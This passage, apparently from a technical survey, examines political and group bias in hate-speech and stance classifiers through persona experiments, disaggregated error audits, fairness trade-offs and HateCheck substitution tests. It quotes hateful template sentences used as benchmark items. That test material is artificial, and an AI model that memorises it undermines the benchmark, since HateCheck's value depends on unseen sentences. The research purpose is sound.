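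These figures are in different units, so they can't be ranked directly. AUC measures how well a model separates hateful texts from harmless ones. A change in average probability could push many texts over the threshold without affecting that ability. An average shift of 0.13 would be substantial for a moderation system.

Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B missed 4% of the hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people and 40% of those about Christians. Since half of the texts about each group were hateful, the published precision implies that it also flagged about 67% of the harmless texts about LGBTQ+ people and 25% of those about Christians. The model ranked hateful texts above harmless ones about equally well for both groups (AUC 0.74 and 0.75), but the fixed cut-off of 0.5 flagged a much larger share of the texts about LGBTQ+ people. The 42-point gap in false positives is about ten times the gap between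 quadrants in Civelli and colleagues' general test, which supports the view that target group matters more than persona for this kind of hate speech.

### Why the two studies differ

The difference between the two studies' results probably comes mostly from whom the abuse targeted. None of the ten groups in Debevc and colleagues' test is a party or a political camp. The studies agree fairly well on general hate speech, where Civelli and colleagues also found only modest shifts. They found large, opposing shifts when the abuse was political.

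Debevc and colleagues averaged each role's effect over all ten groups, which could also have hidden some effects. If a right-wing role made a model more likely to flag hatred of Christians and less likely to flag hatred of Muslims, the two changes would partly cancel. For the same reason, a test that pooled attacks on Democrats and Republicans would have found little difference between Llama 70B's left and right personas.

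The instructions also differed. Civelli and colleagues told the model to adopt the persona's biases and report what the persona would consider hateful. Debevc and colleagues described the role and then asked about the text itself. A model could follow that prompt and still apply a definition of hate speech that doesn't depend on the reader's politics. Weak personas are a less likely explanation, given how far the roles shifted the larger models' questionnaire results.

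The models also differed, so explaining the gap would require an experiment that varies one element at a time. Running both prompts on the same models, with political and non-political targets, would show how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from the texts.

### Stance detection without an assigned role

Persona experiments show how a model behaves when a prompt assigns it a political identity, but not which way it leans by default. Civelli and colleagues report no results for the political posts without a persona. Evidence about models without a persona comes mainly from stance detection and sentiment analysis.

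Researchers often use prompted models for zero-shot stance detection, in which the model gets no labelled examples for the target. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, point out that this lets a classifier handle new targets, such as a candidate who has just entered a race. They also note that a writer may express support for one politician only through hostility to a rival. A model needs background knowledge of who opposes whom to detect that support, but the same knowledge can lead it to guess a writer's position from cues unrelated to the argument.

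Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether models classify some political stances more accurately than others. They ran seven language models with four kinds of prompt on two datasets of tweets and one of news articles. Civelli and colleagues summarise the result as uneven accuracy across viewpoints. Uneven accuracy alone does not establish the direction of any bias. A model that does badly on one camp's posts may be labelling them as the opposing stance or as neutral, and the posts may simply be harder to interpret. *Read Between the Lines* reports that Ng and colleagues got the best stance classification from prompts that asked the models to reason, but better overall accuracy could still leave a gap between viewpoints.

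*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that models confuse sentiment with stance and favour certain people and topics. The bias it measured was relatively large for Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, abortion and the feminist movement, and larger bias usually went with poorer stance detection. The measure is a standard deviation, so it shows the size of the imbalance but not which side it disadvantages. The confusion with sentiment suggests that people whose tone doesn't match their position are at risk of being misclassified.

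### Whose stance the models missed

Dubreuil and colleagues do report directions. They prompted five models, all now old (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5), to label posts as for or against a target. To measure how complex each post was, they used the Flesch formula, in which a higher score means easier text:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

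One study sorted posts into four levels of difficulty and compared how often the models recognised each stance at each level. The clearest result was for marijuana, where Mistral, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 recognised opposition less often when the writer used simple language. Mistral's recognition rate fell by as much as 40 percentage points.

The direction of the errors changed for other targets. The same three models tended to read complex posts as favouring Barack Obama, while Falcon tended to do the reverse. All five models were less likely to detect opposition to Joe Biden in the most complex tweets. GPT-3.5 and Llama labelled complex posts as opposed to gay rights more often than simple ones, which could misclassify articulate supporters as opponents. Across these results, the errors did not consistently disadvantage any one political camp. They hid opponents of marijuana who wrote simply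 and opponents of Biden who wrote elaborately.

The researchers call these patterns stereotypes, but they used real posts that differed in more than difficulty. A long, qualified argument against legalising marijuana differs in content from a short one, and either may state its conclusion more openly. The samples were also small. Balancing left 262 debate posts at each level across four topics, or about 65 per topic. The researchers redrew samples 1,000 times, but this did not add new posts. A stronger test would be to rewrite the same argument in simple and complex prose and check that readers still saw the same stance.

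The dialect results need even more caution. According to the abstract, models associate African American English with opposition to Trump, but the paper's analysis reports very little such bias. The few visible effects were mainly in FLAN-T5, which recognised opposition to Trump more readily in African American English and opposition to Biden more readily in Standard American English. It would therefore miss more of the criticism of Biden in African American English and of Trump in Standard American English. The sorting software identified only 339 of the roughly 20,900 tweets as African American English.

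Some misses may be failures to answer rather than reversals. Although the prompt allowed only "favor" or "against", Llama gave neither answer for 61% of the tweets in the dialect test, and Mistral gave neither for 66% of those in the complexity test. Leaving a critic out of the count would distort a survey of opinion less than recording that critic as a supporter.

Some researchers deliberately give the model information about the writer. *Read Between the Lines* cites Sucu and colleagues (2025), who found that adding such information to the prompt improved stance accuracy on a political forum by 17.5% to 38.5%. But a model told that a writer usually supports a party may misclassify the writer's criticism of that party as sarcasm or support. Overall accuracy could still rise, because most people on such a forum probably post views consistent with their past ones.

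### Different politicians in the same sentence

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) controlled for content by inserting the names of 1,319 politicians from many countries into the same 450 sentences. They chose sentences from European news coverage that would still make sense about someone else, a third each positive, neutral and negative toward the person named. Seven models, given no assigned role, judged the sentiment toward each politician in six languages, producing nearly 25 million judgements.

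The correct label should not depend on the name. To measure how often it did, the researchers used entropy, which is zero when all the names in a sentence receive the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. Over $m$ sentences, their inconsistency score is

$$IC = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(Y_i)$$

where $H(Y_i)$ is the entropy of the labels for sentence $i$. Every model was inconsistent in every language. The score itself has no political direction, so the researchers also averaged the sentiment for each political camp. Left, centre-left and centrist politicians received more positive labels than average, while right-wing and far-right politicians received more negative ones. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Qwen 72B and Llama 3 70B showed stronger political differences than the smaller models in their families,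 even though larger models were generally more accurate.

A classifier of political posts is therefore more likely to miss praise of a far-right politician, or even count it as criticism, than identical praise of a centrist. It is also more likely to miss criticism of a left-wing politician. The error depends on the politician mentioned, so people from any party could be misread. Marine Le Pen's average score was −0.28 and Donald Trump's −0.23, on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

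The camps contain very different people, though. The list of politicians included Adolf Hitler (−0.81) and Joseph Stalin (−0.34) alongside current party leaders, so a camp's average is a poor guide to its typical member. The significance tests compared ranks, which limits the influence of a few extreme scores. When the researchers replaced each politician's name with an invented one matched for sex, birth year and country, the political differences largely disappeared. The models still scored women's names slightly higher, and Russian and other non-Western names lower. They were therefore responding mostly to what they had learned about the real politicians.

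The prompt may also have contributed. It included nine labelled examples, chosen because they improved accuracy over a prompt with none. All three negative examples were about politicians of the right or centre-right, one about Le Pen and two about Angela Merkel, who was also the subject of one positive example. The Le Pen sentence said only that other candidates would seek the votes of people who had backed her "discourse". A model could learn from it to label a sentence negative just because it names her. Elbouanani and colleagues found similar political patterns when they changed the format of the answers, but changing the politicians in the examples would be a more telling check.

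Debevc and colleagues compared models with and without an assigned political role on a related sentiment task, which was to judge whether each of 30 debate propositions was positive or negative toward a stated target. Models without a role were the most accurate on average. A centrist role lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and left, right, authoritarian and libertarian roles lowered it by 9 to 12. The researchers suggest that a strong role makes the model rely more on its own view of the issue and less on what the proposition says.

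The default models' errors were also lopsided. On the seven political propositions, Gemma 3 27B classified only 40% of the positive judgements as positive, compared with 60% on social topics. Voter photo identification was among the topics that were difficult for larger models. With so few propositions, one or two hard items could account for the gap. The labels also describe the propositions rather than the opinions of any group of writers.

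## Comparing error rates between viewpoints

Researchers compare a classifier's errors between viewpoints using a group audit, which computer scientists call disaggregated evaluation. The arithmetic is simple, but in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) warn that the choices researchers make beforehand influence the results and the conclusions they can draw.

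### The steps of an audit

Auditors start by defining the groups, preferably before they see the classifier's output. The dissenting group might be comments that opposed a vaccine mandate while it was in force and most of the public supported it, and the mainstream group would then be comments that supported the mandate. Readers assign each comment to a group by what it argues, regardless of its author's party or dialect.

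The auditors then draw a random sample from each group, using the same platform, months and discussions. The sample has to include comments that the classifier did not flag. Flagged comments are enough to calculate precision, but the false positive rate also depends on how many harmless comments were not flagged.

Next, annotators label every comment as abusive or harmless without seeing the classifier's prediction, which can influence their labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers tagged excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some workers saw tags suggested by a language model and others saw none. The suggestions didn't make the work faster, but workers adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed, and the models scored significantly higher when evaluated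 against those labels.

Once they have the labels, the auditors count the errors in each group, calculate an uncertainty interval for each gap in error rates, and repeat the comparison at other classification thresholds.

### A worked example

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 mainstream and 1,000 dissenting comments, and annotators judge 100 in each group abusive.

| | Mainstream | Dissenting |
|---|---|---|
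| Abusive and flagged | 85 | 85 |
| Abusive and missed | 15 | 15 |
| Harmless and flagged | 27 | 81 |
| Harmless and left alone | 873 | 819 |
| False positive rate | 27/900 = 3% | 81/900 = 9% |
| False negative rate | 15/100 = 15% | 15/100 = 15% |
| Precision | 85/112 = 76% | 85/166 = 51% |

The classifier labels 85 + 873 + 85 + 819 = 1,862 of the 2,000 comments correctly, so its pooled accuracy is 93.1%. This figure does not show that a harmless dissenting comment is three times as likely to be flagged as a harmless mainstream one. About a quarter of the flags on mainstream comments are wrong, compared with about half of those on dissenting comments.

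If annotators had seen the classifier's flags while labelling, the measured gap would have been smaller. For example, if they had accepted a third of the wrong flags as correct, the measured false positive rates would have been 2.0% and 6.2%.

The gap of 6 percentage points comes from a sample, so it needs an interval. With false positive rates $r_M$ and $r_D$ and $n_M$ and $n_D$ harmless comments, the usual approximate 95% interval is

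$$(r_D - r_M) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_D(1-r_D)}{n_D}+\frac{r_M(1-r_M)}{n_M}}$$

With 900 harmless comments per group, this gives 6 ± 2.2 points, or 3.8 to 8.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. With only 90 harmless comments per group, the same rates would give an interval from −0.9 to 12.9 points. That interval includes both no gap and a gap twice as large as the one observed, so an audit of that size could not show whether the classifier was biased or fair.

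The identical false negative rates in the full audit are also uncertain, because each group had only 100 abusive comments. The interval for the difference between the rates is about ±10 points.

### How many comments are enough

At these error rates, an audit needs about 240 harmless comments per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point gap. Distinguishing 3% from 4% would take about 5,300 per group. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias by the number of texts needed to detect a gap, with fewer texts indicating more bias. By the standard approximation, detecting a gap between 47% and 53% would take about 1,090 texts per group, so this measure would treat it as a much smaller bias than the equally wide gap between 3% and 9%.

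Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, argues that most datasets built to test for bias are too small to detect any but the most extreme cases. The paper's confidence intervals use Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. In its main example, a system is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, and establishing this with 95% confidence takes 11,903 sentences. The largest such dataset then available had 3,160 sentences.

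That number assumes the greatest possible variance, which would occur only if the system got nearly every sentence wrong. If the system's error rates were 5% and 10%, the same formula would give only about 980 sentences. For the two-group example above, it gives about 570 harmless comments in total, so the full audit has enough comments but the smaller one still does not. The intervals are also wider than necessary. In Ethayarajh's own test, the 95% intervals contained the true value every time, even with samples of 100.

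The simple formula treats every comment as independent, so it can also understate the uncertainty, for example if a few prolific authors wrote most of the wrongly flagged comments. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of toxicity in online communities that discuss AI, deals with this by resampling whole communities instead of single posts. An audit of viewpoints could resample authors in the same way.

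Splitting the groups further, for instance by topic or language, quickly leaves too few comments in each subgroup. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates performance for all the subgroups together with a regression, and reports reliable results for groups with fewer than 25 observations. The regression uses data from similar groups to estimate each one, so it could smooth away an error that affects only one small group.

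### Repeating the audit across thresholds

A gap in error rates found at one threshold might not be typical of the classifier. The table extends the worked example to a lower and a higher threshold, on the assumption that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Harmless mainstream comments flagged | Harmless dissenting comments flagged | Abusive comments missed, both groups |
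|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8.4% | 20.0% | 6% |
| Original | 3.0% | 9.0% | 15% |
| Higher | 0.9% | 3.3% | 30% |

Raising the threshold shrinks the gap between the groups from about 12 points to about 2, but increases the ratio from 2.4 to 3.8. A company could truthfully report that the stricter threshold narrowed the gap, and a critic that it made the treatment more unequal. Auditors can avoid such selective reporting by publishing the rates for both groups and naming the main threshold in advance.

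AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, but it can make a large gap in errors look small. In this example, the AUC is 0.98 for the mainstream group and 0.95 for the dissenting group, although one group's false positive rate is three times the other's at the original threshold.

AUC is more useful for telling whether errors come from a badly placed threshold or from badly ranked scores. *Lost in Moderation* tested Perspective on a dataset of mostly implicit, machine-written hate speech. At the threshold used, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, but its AUC was 0.83. The scores contained much more information than the verdicts, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts.

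### Why the measures conflict

In the worked example, both groups had the same prevalence (share of abusive comments), but real political groups may differ. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes, a system on X in which a correction counts as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Among posts with helpful notes, 2.3 times as many came from Republicans as from Democrats, although Republicans did not post more overall. Users chose which posts to write notes on, so the ratio does not measure prevalence in a random sample. It is still evidence that prevalence can differ, which matters because an identity links prevalence to the error rates.

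Let $p$ be a group's prevalence. Of $N$ comments, $pN$ are abusive, and the classifier catches $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ harmless comments gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

The last factor, $1-\text{FNR}$, is recall, the share of abuse caught. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable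 for both groups. In the disputed Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equally reliable ratings, the false positive and false negative rates could not both match across the groups.

The mainstream group has a precision of 76%, recall of 85% and false positive rate of 3%. If 200 of the 1,000 dissenting comments are abusive instead of 100, a classifier can match any two of these rates in the dissenting group, but the third will differ.

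| Equal in both groups | Measure that differs | Mainstream | Dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | False positive rate | 3% | 6.75% |
| Recall and false positive rate | Precision | 76% | 88% |
| Precision and false positive rate | Recall | 85% | 38% |

*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) notes that the conflict disappears if the classifier is infallible or trivial, but neither exception helps a working moderation system. The identity also doesn't account for every gap. In the original worked example, prevalence was equal, so the identity didn't require the classifier to flag three times as many harmless dissenting comments.

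A gap in false positive rates that persists across a threshold sweep does not show that a score means something different for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which the score is calibrated, so a given value means the same probability in each group, but prevalence is 50% in one group and 30% in the other. The group with the higher prevalence has the higher false positive rate at every shared threshold.

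Prevalence also affects results from balanced test sets. The *Lost in Moderation* audit used equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, which removes differences in prevalence between groups. But in the worked example, where 10% of comments are abusive, the classifier has a precision of 76% on mainstream comments and 51% on dissenting ones. If half of each sample were abusive, those figures would rise to 97% and 90%, so a balanced test would make the classifier's flags look far more reliable than they would be in use.

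### Which measure to equalise

The argument for equal false positive rates is that people who break no rule should face the same risk of being silenced, whatever their opinion. The false positive rate is also the measure that most closely matches the complaint that moderation punishes dissent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar argument about detention, where a false positive is a person who is detained but would not have offended.

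*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using equal false positive rates as the measure of fairness. One difficulty is that the rate depends on a group's other posts. If the dissenters in the worked example also posted 900 greetings, all correctly left alone, their false positive rate would fall from 9% to 4.5%, even though every political comment would be treated as before. Equalising the rates can also leave a group worse off. In the calibrated example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, lowering one group's threshold equalises the false positive rates only by raising that group's rate to 26.9%.

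Equal false negative rates protect the targets of abusive comments, because if a classifier misses more abuse from one camp, that camp's opponents get less protection. This measure is most appropriate when a flag only sends a post to a human reviewer, since a wrong flag then does the author little harm and no one reviews a missed post.

Equal precision matters to people who act on the flags. A moderator who learns that most flags are right may start approving them quickly, which would harm dissenters more in the worked example. Calibration is the equivalent for scores and suits researchers or platforms that set their own thresholds.

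In *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, Mosleh (2024) and colleagues conclude that unequal suspension rates are not evidence of bias one way or the other. Some critics of moderation compare only the share of each group that a platform sanctions. The researchers studied 9,000 Twitter users who posted election hashtags in October 2020. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who used a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who used a pro-Biden one. The first group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, and this held when politically balanced panels of ordinary people rated the sites. Equal suspension rates would not be evidence of fairness either, since a platform could reach them by being lenient with one side.

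An audit of how a classifier treats dissenting comments needs both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. A classifier that flagged hardly any of these comments would have a low false positive rate for them but would miss most of the abusive ones.

### When the mix of texts looks like bias

Two groups can have the same prevalence and still differ in how hard their comments are to classify. Suppose the classifier in the worked example wrongly flags 10% of harmless angry comments and 1% of harmless calm ones, whichever side wrote them.

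| | Angry comments flagged | Calm comments flagged | All harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 20 of 200 | 7 of 700 | 27 of 900 (3%) |
| Dissenting | 80 of 800 | 1 of 100 | 81 of 900 (9%) |

The whole 6-point gap comes from the larger share of angry comments in the dissenting group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose data differ. They suggest reweighting the full sample to match one group's mix and comparing the error rates again. Here, a full sample with the dissenters' share of angry comments would have the same 9% false positive rate as the dissenters, so the adjusted gap is zero.

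Adjusting for other differences between groups often explains only part of a gap in error rates. In the COMPAS data, the odds of a wrongful high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

A classifier can be unfair even when the adjusted gap is zero. In the example, harmless dissenters still lose three times as many comments, and they may be angry because of the policy they oppose. The adjustment helps with fixing the problem by tracing it to how the classifier handles anger. Pfohl and colleagues also caution that a poor model can pass this test. A classifier that flagged every angry comment would appear to treat both sides alike after the adjustment for anger.

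Viewpoint poses a further problem because the text itself determines which group a comment belongs to. Pfohl and colleagues find that when two groups' texts hardly overlap, adjusting for everything in the text accounts for any difference in performance. An auditor who compared only comments with identical content could not compare mainstream comments with dissenting ones. Adjusting for a few chosen features, such as swearing, length or quotation, avoids this problem but leaves other differences between the groups' comments uncontrolled. Tests that change a single term and keep the rest of the wording fixed control for those differences, but they can't show how often errors occur in ordinary posts.

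Mix and prevalence also affect research that uses a classifier to compare groups. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the detector flagged 3.1% of posts in general AI communities as toxic, while human annotators marked 1.8%. Correcting the prevalence estimate therefore widened the measured gap between these communities and more polarised ones.

### Using uncertainty instead of errors

In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) propose comparing a model's uncertainty on labels from different groups of annotators. They tested eight fine-tuned classifiers and three prompted language models on two hate speech datasets that record annotators' gender and ethnicity. SBIC has 44,671 messages with about three labels each, and CREHate has 1,580 with about 27 each. The researchers divided the annotators into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women.

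The method starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives to the labels and the values they should have, 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. Urbinati and colleagues score the model once against an individual annotator's label and once against the majority label, then subtract. If the annotator agrees with the majority, the difference is zero. If the annotator disagrees, there are two labels, and the model gives the majority label a probability of $q$, the difference is

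$$q^2-(1-q)^2 = 2q-1$$

This difference is positive when the model agrees with the majority and negative when it agrees with the outvoted annotator. For each group, the researchers counted the negative, zero and positive differences and measured how far that distribution was from the distribution for all annotators. They call this measure uncertainty divergence, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B, multiplied by 10,000.

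| Dataset | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 0.8 | 10 | 39 | 42 |
| CREHate | 8 | 6 | 3 | 15 |

On SBIC, one of the two non-white groups had the highest divergence for all 11 models. Urbinati and colleagues conclude that their method reveals bias against non-white people that accuracy scores miss. The CREHate results support this less well, because non-white women had the highest divergence for seven models but non-white men had the lowest for ten. The eleventh model, a Twitter-trained RoBERTa, has published CREHate figures identical to another model's SBIC figures, which suggests a copying error.

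Accuracy followed a different pattern, with models predicting women's labels better than men's, by F1, in 15 of 22 comparisons. The researchers found no significant relationship between F1 and their uncertainty scores, but 11 models are too few to rule one out. Their two fairness rankings also differ. MuRIL, a fine-tuned classifier, had the lowest uncertainty of all the models, but when the researchers clustered annotators by the model's uncertainty about their labels, its clusters differed most in gender and ethnicity.

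Uncertainty divergence makes little use of a model's confidence because it reduces each difference to negative, zero or positive. A model that is 51% sure of the majority label counts the same as one that is 99% sure. Most differences are zero, since only 4.9% of individual labels in SBIC and 9.7% in CREHate differed from the gold label. A group's score therefore depends heavily on how often its members disagree with the majority, which is a property of the annotators rather than the model. Group size also affects the score, because a large group makes up much of the pool the method compares it to.

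Even a better measure of uncertainty could not replace an audit of errors. A model can be confidently wrong about dissenting comments, in which case low uncertainty would hide the bias. High uncertainty doesn't reveal whether the mistakes are wrong flags or missed abuse. The groups in this study also consist of annotators rather than commenters, and the datasets' labels were not divided by political viewpoint. Applying the method to the ratings that Weerasooriya and colleagues collected from Democrats, Republicans and independents would show which group's judgments a model tends to follow, but it would not identify the groups whose comments are wrongly flagged.

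## Testing a classifier by changing one term at a time

A substitution test changes only one term in a text and checks whether the label changes. If a classifier flags "I can't stand Muslims" but not "I can't stand Christians", the different labels can't be due to tone, length or topic, because the sentences differ only in the group they name. Those explanations are harder to rule out in an audit of ordinary posts.

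Some edits should leave the label unchanged and others should reverse it, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". A good test includes both kinds, since a classifier that gave every text the same label would pass a test that only counted unwanted label changes. It also needs many sentences and some irrelevant edits for comparison, because classifiers sometimes change a label after an edit that shouldn't matter.

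### How HateCheck works

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a suite of such sentences for testing hate speech classifiers. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. From this they listed 59 abilities a classifier might need. They kept 29, dropping those that needed context beyond a single text and those, such as recognising hateful humour, where people disagree about the right label.

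Each ability has its own test. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it, such as counter-speech and negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die"). Most sentences come from templates like "I hate ___", which the researchers filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and all others made from its template. This left 3,728 sentences, 2,563 of them hateful.

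HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Political and economic groups are not protected, so "Death to all capitalists" has the gold label non-hateful. The definition therefore determines how much the suite can show about political speech.

The first results, from December 2020 and January 2021, are now mainly of historical interest. Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two collections of tweets and also tested two commercial systems, including Perspective. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

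| Test sentences | BERT, trained on 24,783 tweets | BERT, trained on 99,996 tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates naming women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 |
| Templates naming disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 |
| Templates naming immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 |
| Templates naming the other four groups | 69–74 | 69–74 | 80–81 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
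| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Abuse of unprotected groups | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 |

The first four rows use the same templates, so the gaps between groups come from the words that name them. The two BERT classifiers shared a design but had different weaknesses, which suggests that their training data caused the difference. Perspective's results were almost identical across the seven groups, but it wrongly flagged 84% of the counter-speech that quoted hate, a problem that a test that only swapped group names would have missed.

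### Measuring the effect of the group name

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four prompted models from Chinese developers in September 2026. In the prompt, they named the task as hate speech without giving a definition, allowed two labels, and asked for a confidence score and a brief reason. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%.

The researchers then took the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. For each group $g$, they calculated its excess error:

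$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(e_{tg} - m_{tg}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model mislabels template $t$ when the template names group $g$, and 0 otherwise. $m_{tg}$ is the share of the other six groups for which the model mislabels the same template.

Tencent's Hy4 Preview classified the hateful template "I really can't stand ___ like you" as harmless when it named women and as hateful when it named any of the other six groups. The template therefore adds $1 - 0/6 = 1$ to the sum for women and $0 - 1/6 \approx -0.17$ to the sum for each other group. If Hy4 had misclassified all seven versions, the template would have added $1 - 6/6 = 0$ to every group's sum, so a template that is hard regardless of the group named doesn't count against any group.

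Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or 9.8%, and about 1.5% of the same statements about the other groups. The excess share of hate missed, averaged over the 325 templates, is therefore 8.3 percentage points.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the label depended on the group | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
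| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

MiniMax was the least accurate model but had the smallest gap between groups. Such gaps barely change balanced accuracy because they come from so few sentences. Hy4's extra misses for women, about 27 sentences, are about 1% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck and lower its balanced accuracy by half a point.

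Hy4 missed some blunt statements, such as "Women are just so sickening." It also tended to miss both a sentence and its misspelled variant. Wang and Song note that the gap runs in the same direction as BERT's in 2021 and call the weakness structural. MiniMax's result counts against that, because it suggests a model of the same generation can largely avoid the problem. The only other clear gap in missed hate was for immigrants, where Hy4's miss rate was 2.9 points higher.

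### False positives that came from the wording

Before Wang and Song controlled for wording, the models also seemed to over-flag harmless sentences about some groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 false positives for Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the 96 harmless templates shared by all seven groups, GLM's excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), or three or four sentences. Most of the other false positive gaps also shrank towards zero.

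The smaller figure shows only that the words "Black people" had little effect on GLM's false flags when the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Black users who write reclaimed slurs would still have their posts flagged, and a platform that looked only at excess error would overlook these users.

Excess error also leaves out mistakes that affect every group equally. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. This is far better than BERT's result, but HateCheck has been public for years, and its sentences may be in newer models' training data.

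### Group hatred described as personal dislike

The models' reasons differed along with their labels. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but the same sentence about trans people as "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group".

Wang and Song looked for this contrast in every template where a model missed the version about women but caught others. They counted a template if the model explained the miss by denying that the text targeted a group or by calling the hostility personal, and cited protected status in explaining at least one correct label. The contrast appeared in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4, nine of 16 for DeepSeek, four of six for GLM and neither of the two for MiniMax.

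A program counted by matching phrases. Its list of personal phrases included "toward a woman" but, as the paper describes it, had no equivalent for trans people or Muslims. This omission could exaggerate the contrast, though the quoted examples show it clearly enough without the counts.

A more serious objection is that swapping the term may change the meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, but "that trans person" mentions a trait the speaker could have left out. A reader might so take "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat against one person and the version about a trans person as a threat against a group. HateCheck's annotators accepted the hateful label for both. The objection also can't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which refers to no individual.

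The stated reasons may not be the real ones either. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model that followed this order would have given its answer before explaining it. Some models may have reasoned beforehand, because Wang and Song left each model's reasoning settings at their defaults. They treat the reasons as a model's stated criteria, not as an account of how it chose the label. Their finding holds in that limited sense and matters to moderators who see such explanations beside a flag.

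Researchers can check a model's stated reason for a label by changing the words that reason depends on. For example, if the stated reason for labeling a sentence harmless is that it targets one person, they can change "women like you" to "all women" and see whether the label changes. If it doesn't, the label probably didn't depend on that reason.

### Adding a definition

A vague prompt might have caused the gap, so Wang and Song repeated the test after adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex and gender identity as protected characteristics. Excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM.

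The definition clearly didn't close the gap, but it may have narrowed it, although Wang and Song conclude that it left the gap intact. The interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so a sizeable improvement is possible. The reasons changed little. Given the definition, DeepSeek still classed the threat to murder "that woman" as violence against an individual and the other six versions as hate speech.

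The definition made Hy4 worse on statements about immigrants, raising its excess misses for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national or ethnic origin but does not mention immigrants, and Hy4 missed 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. HateCheck counts immigrants under national origin.

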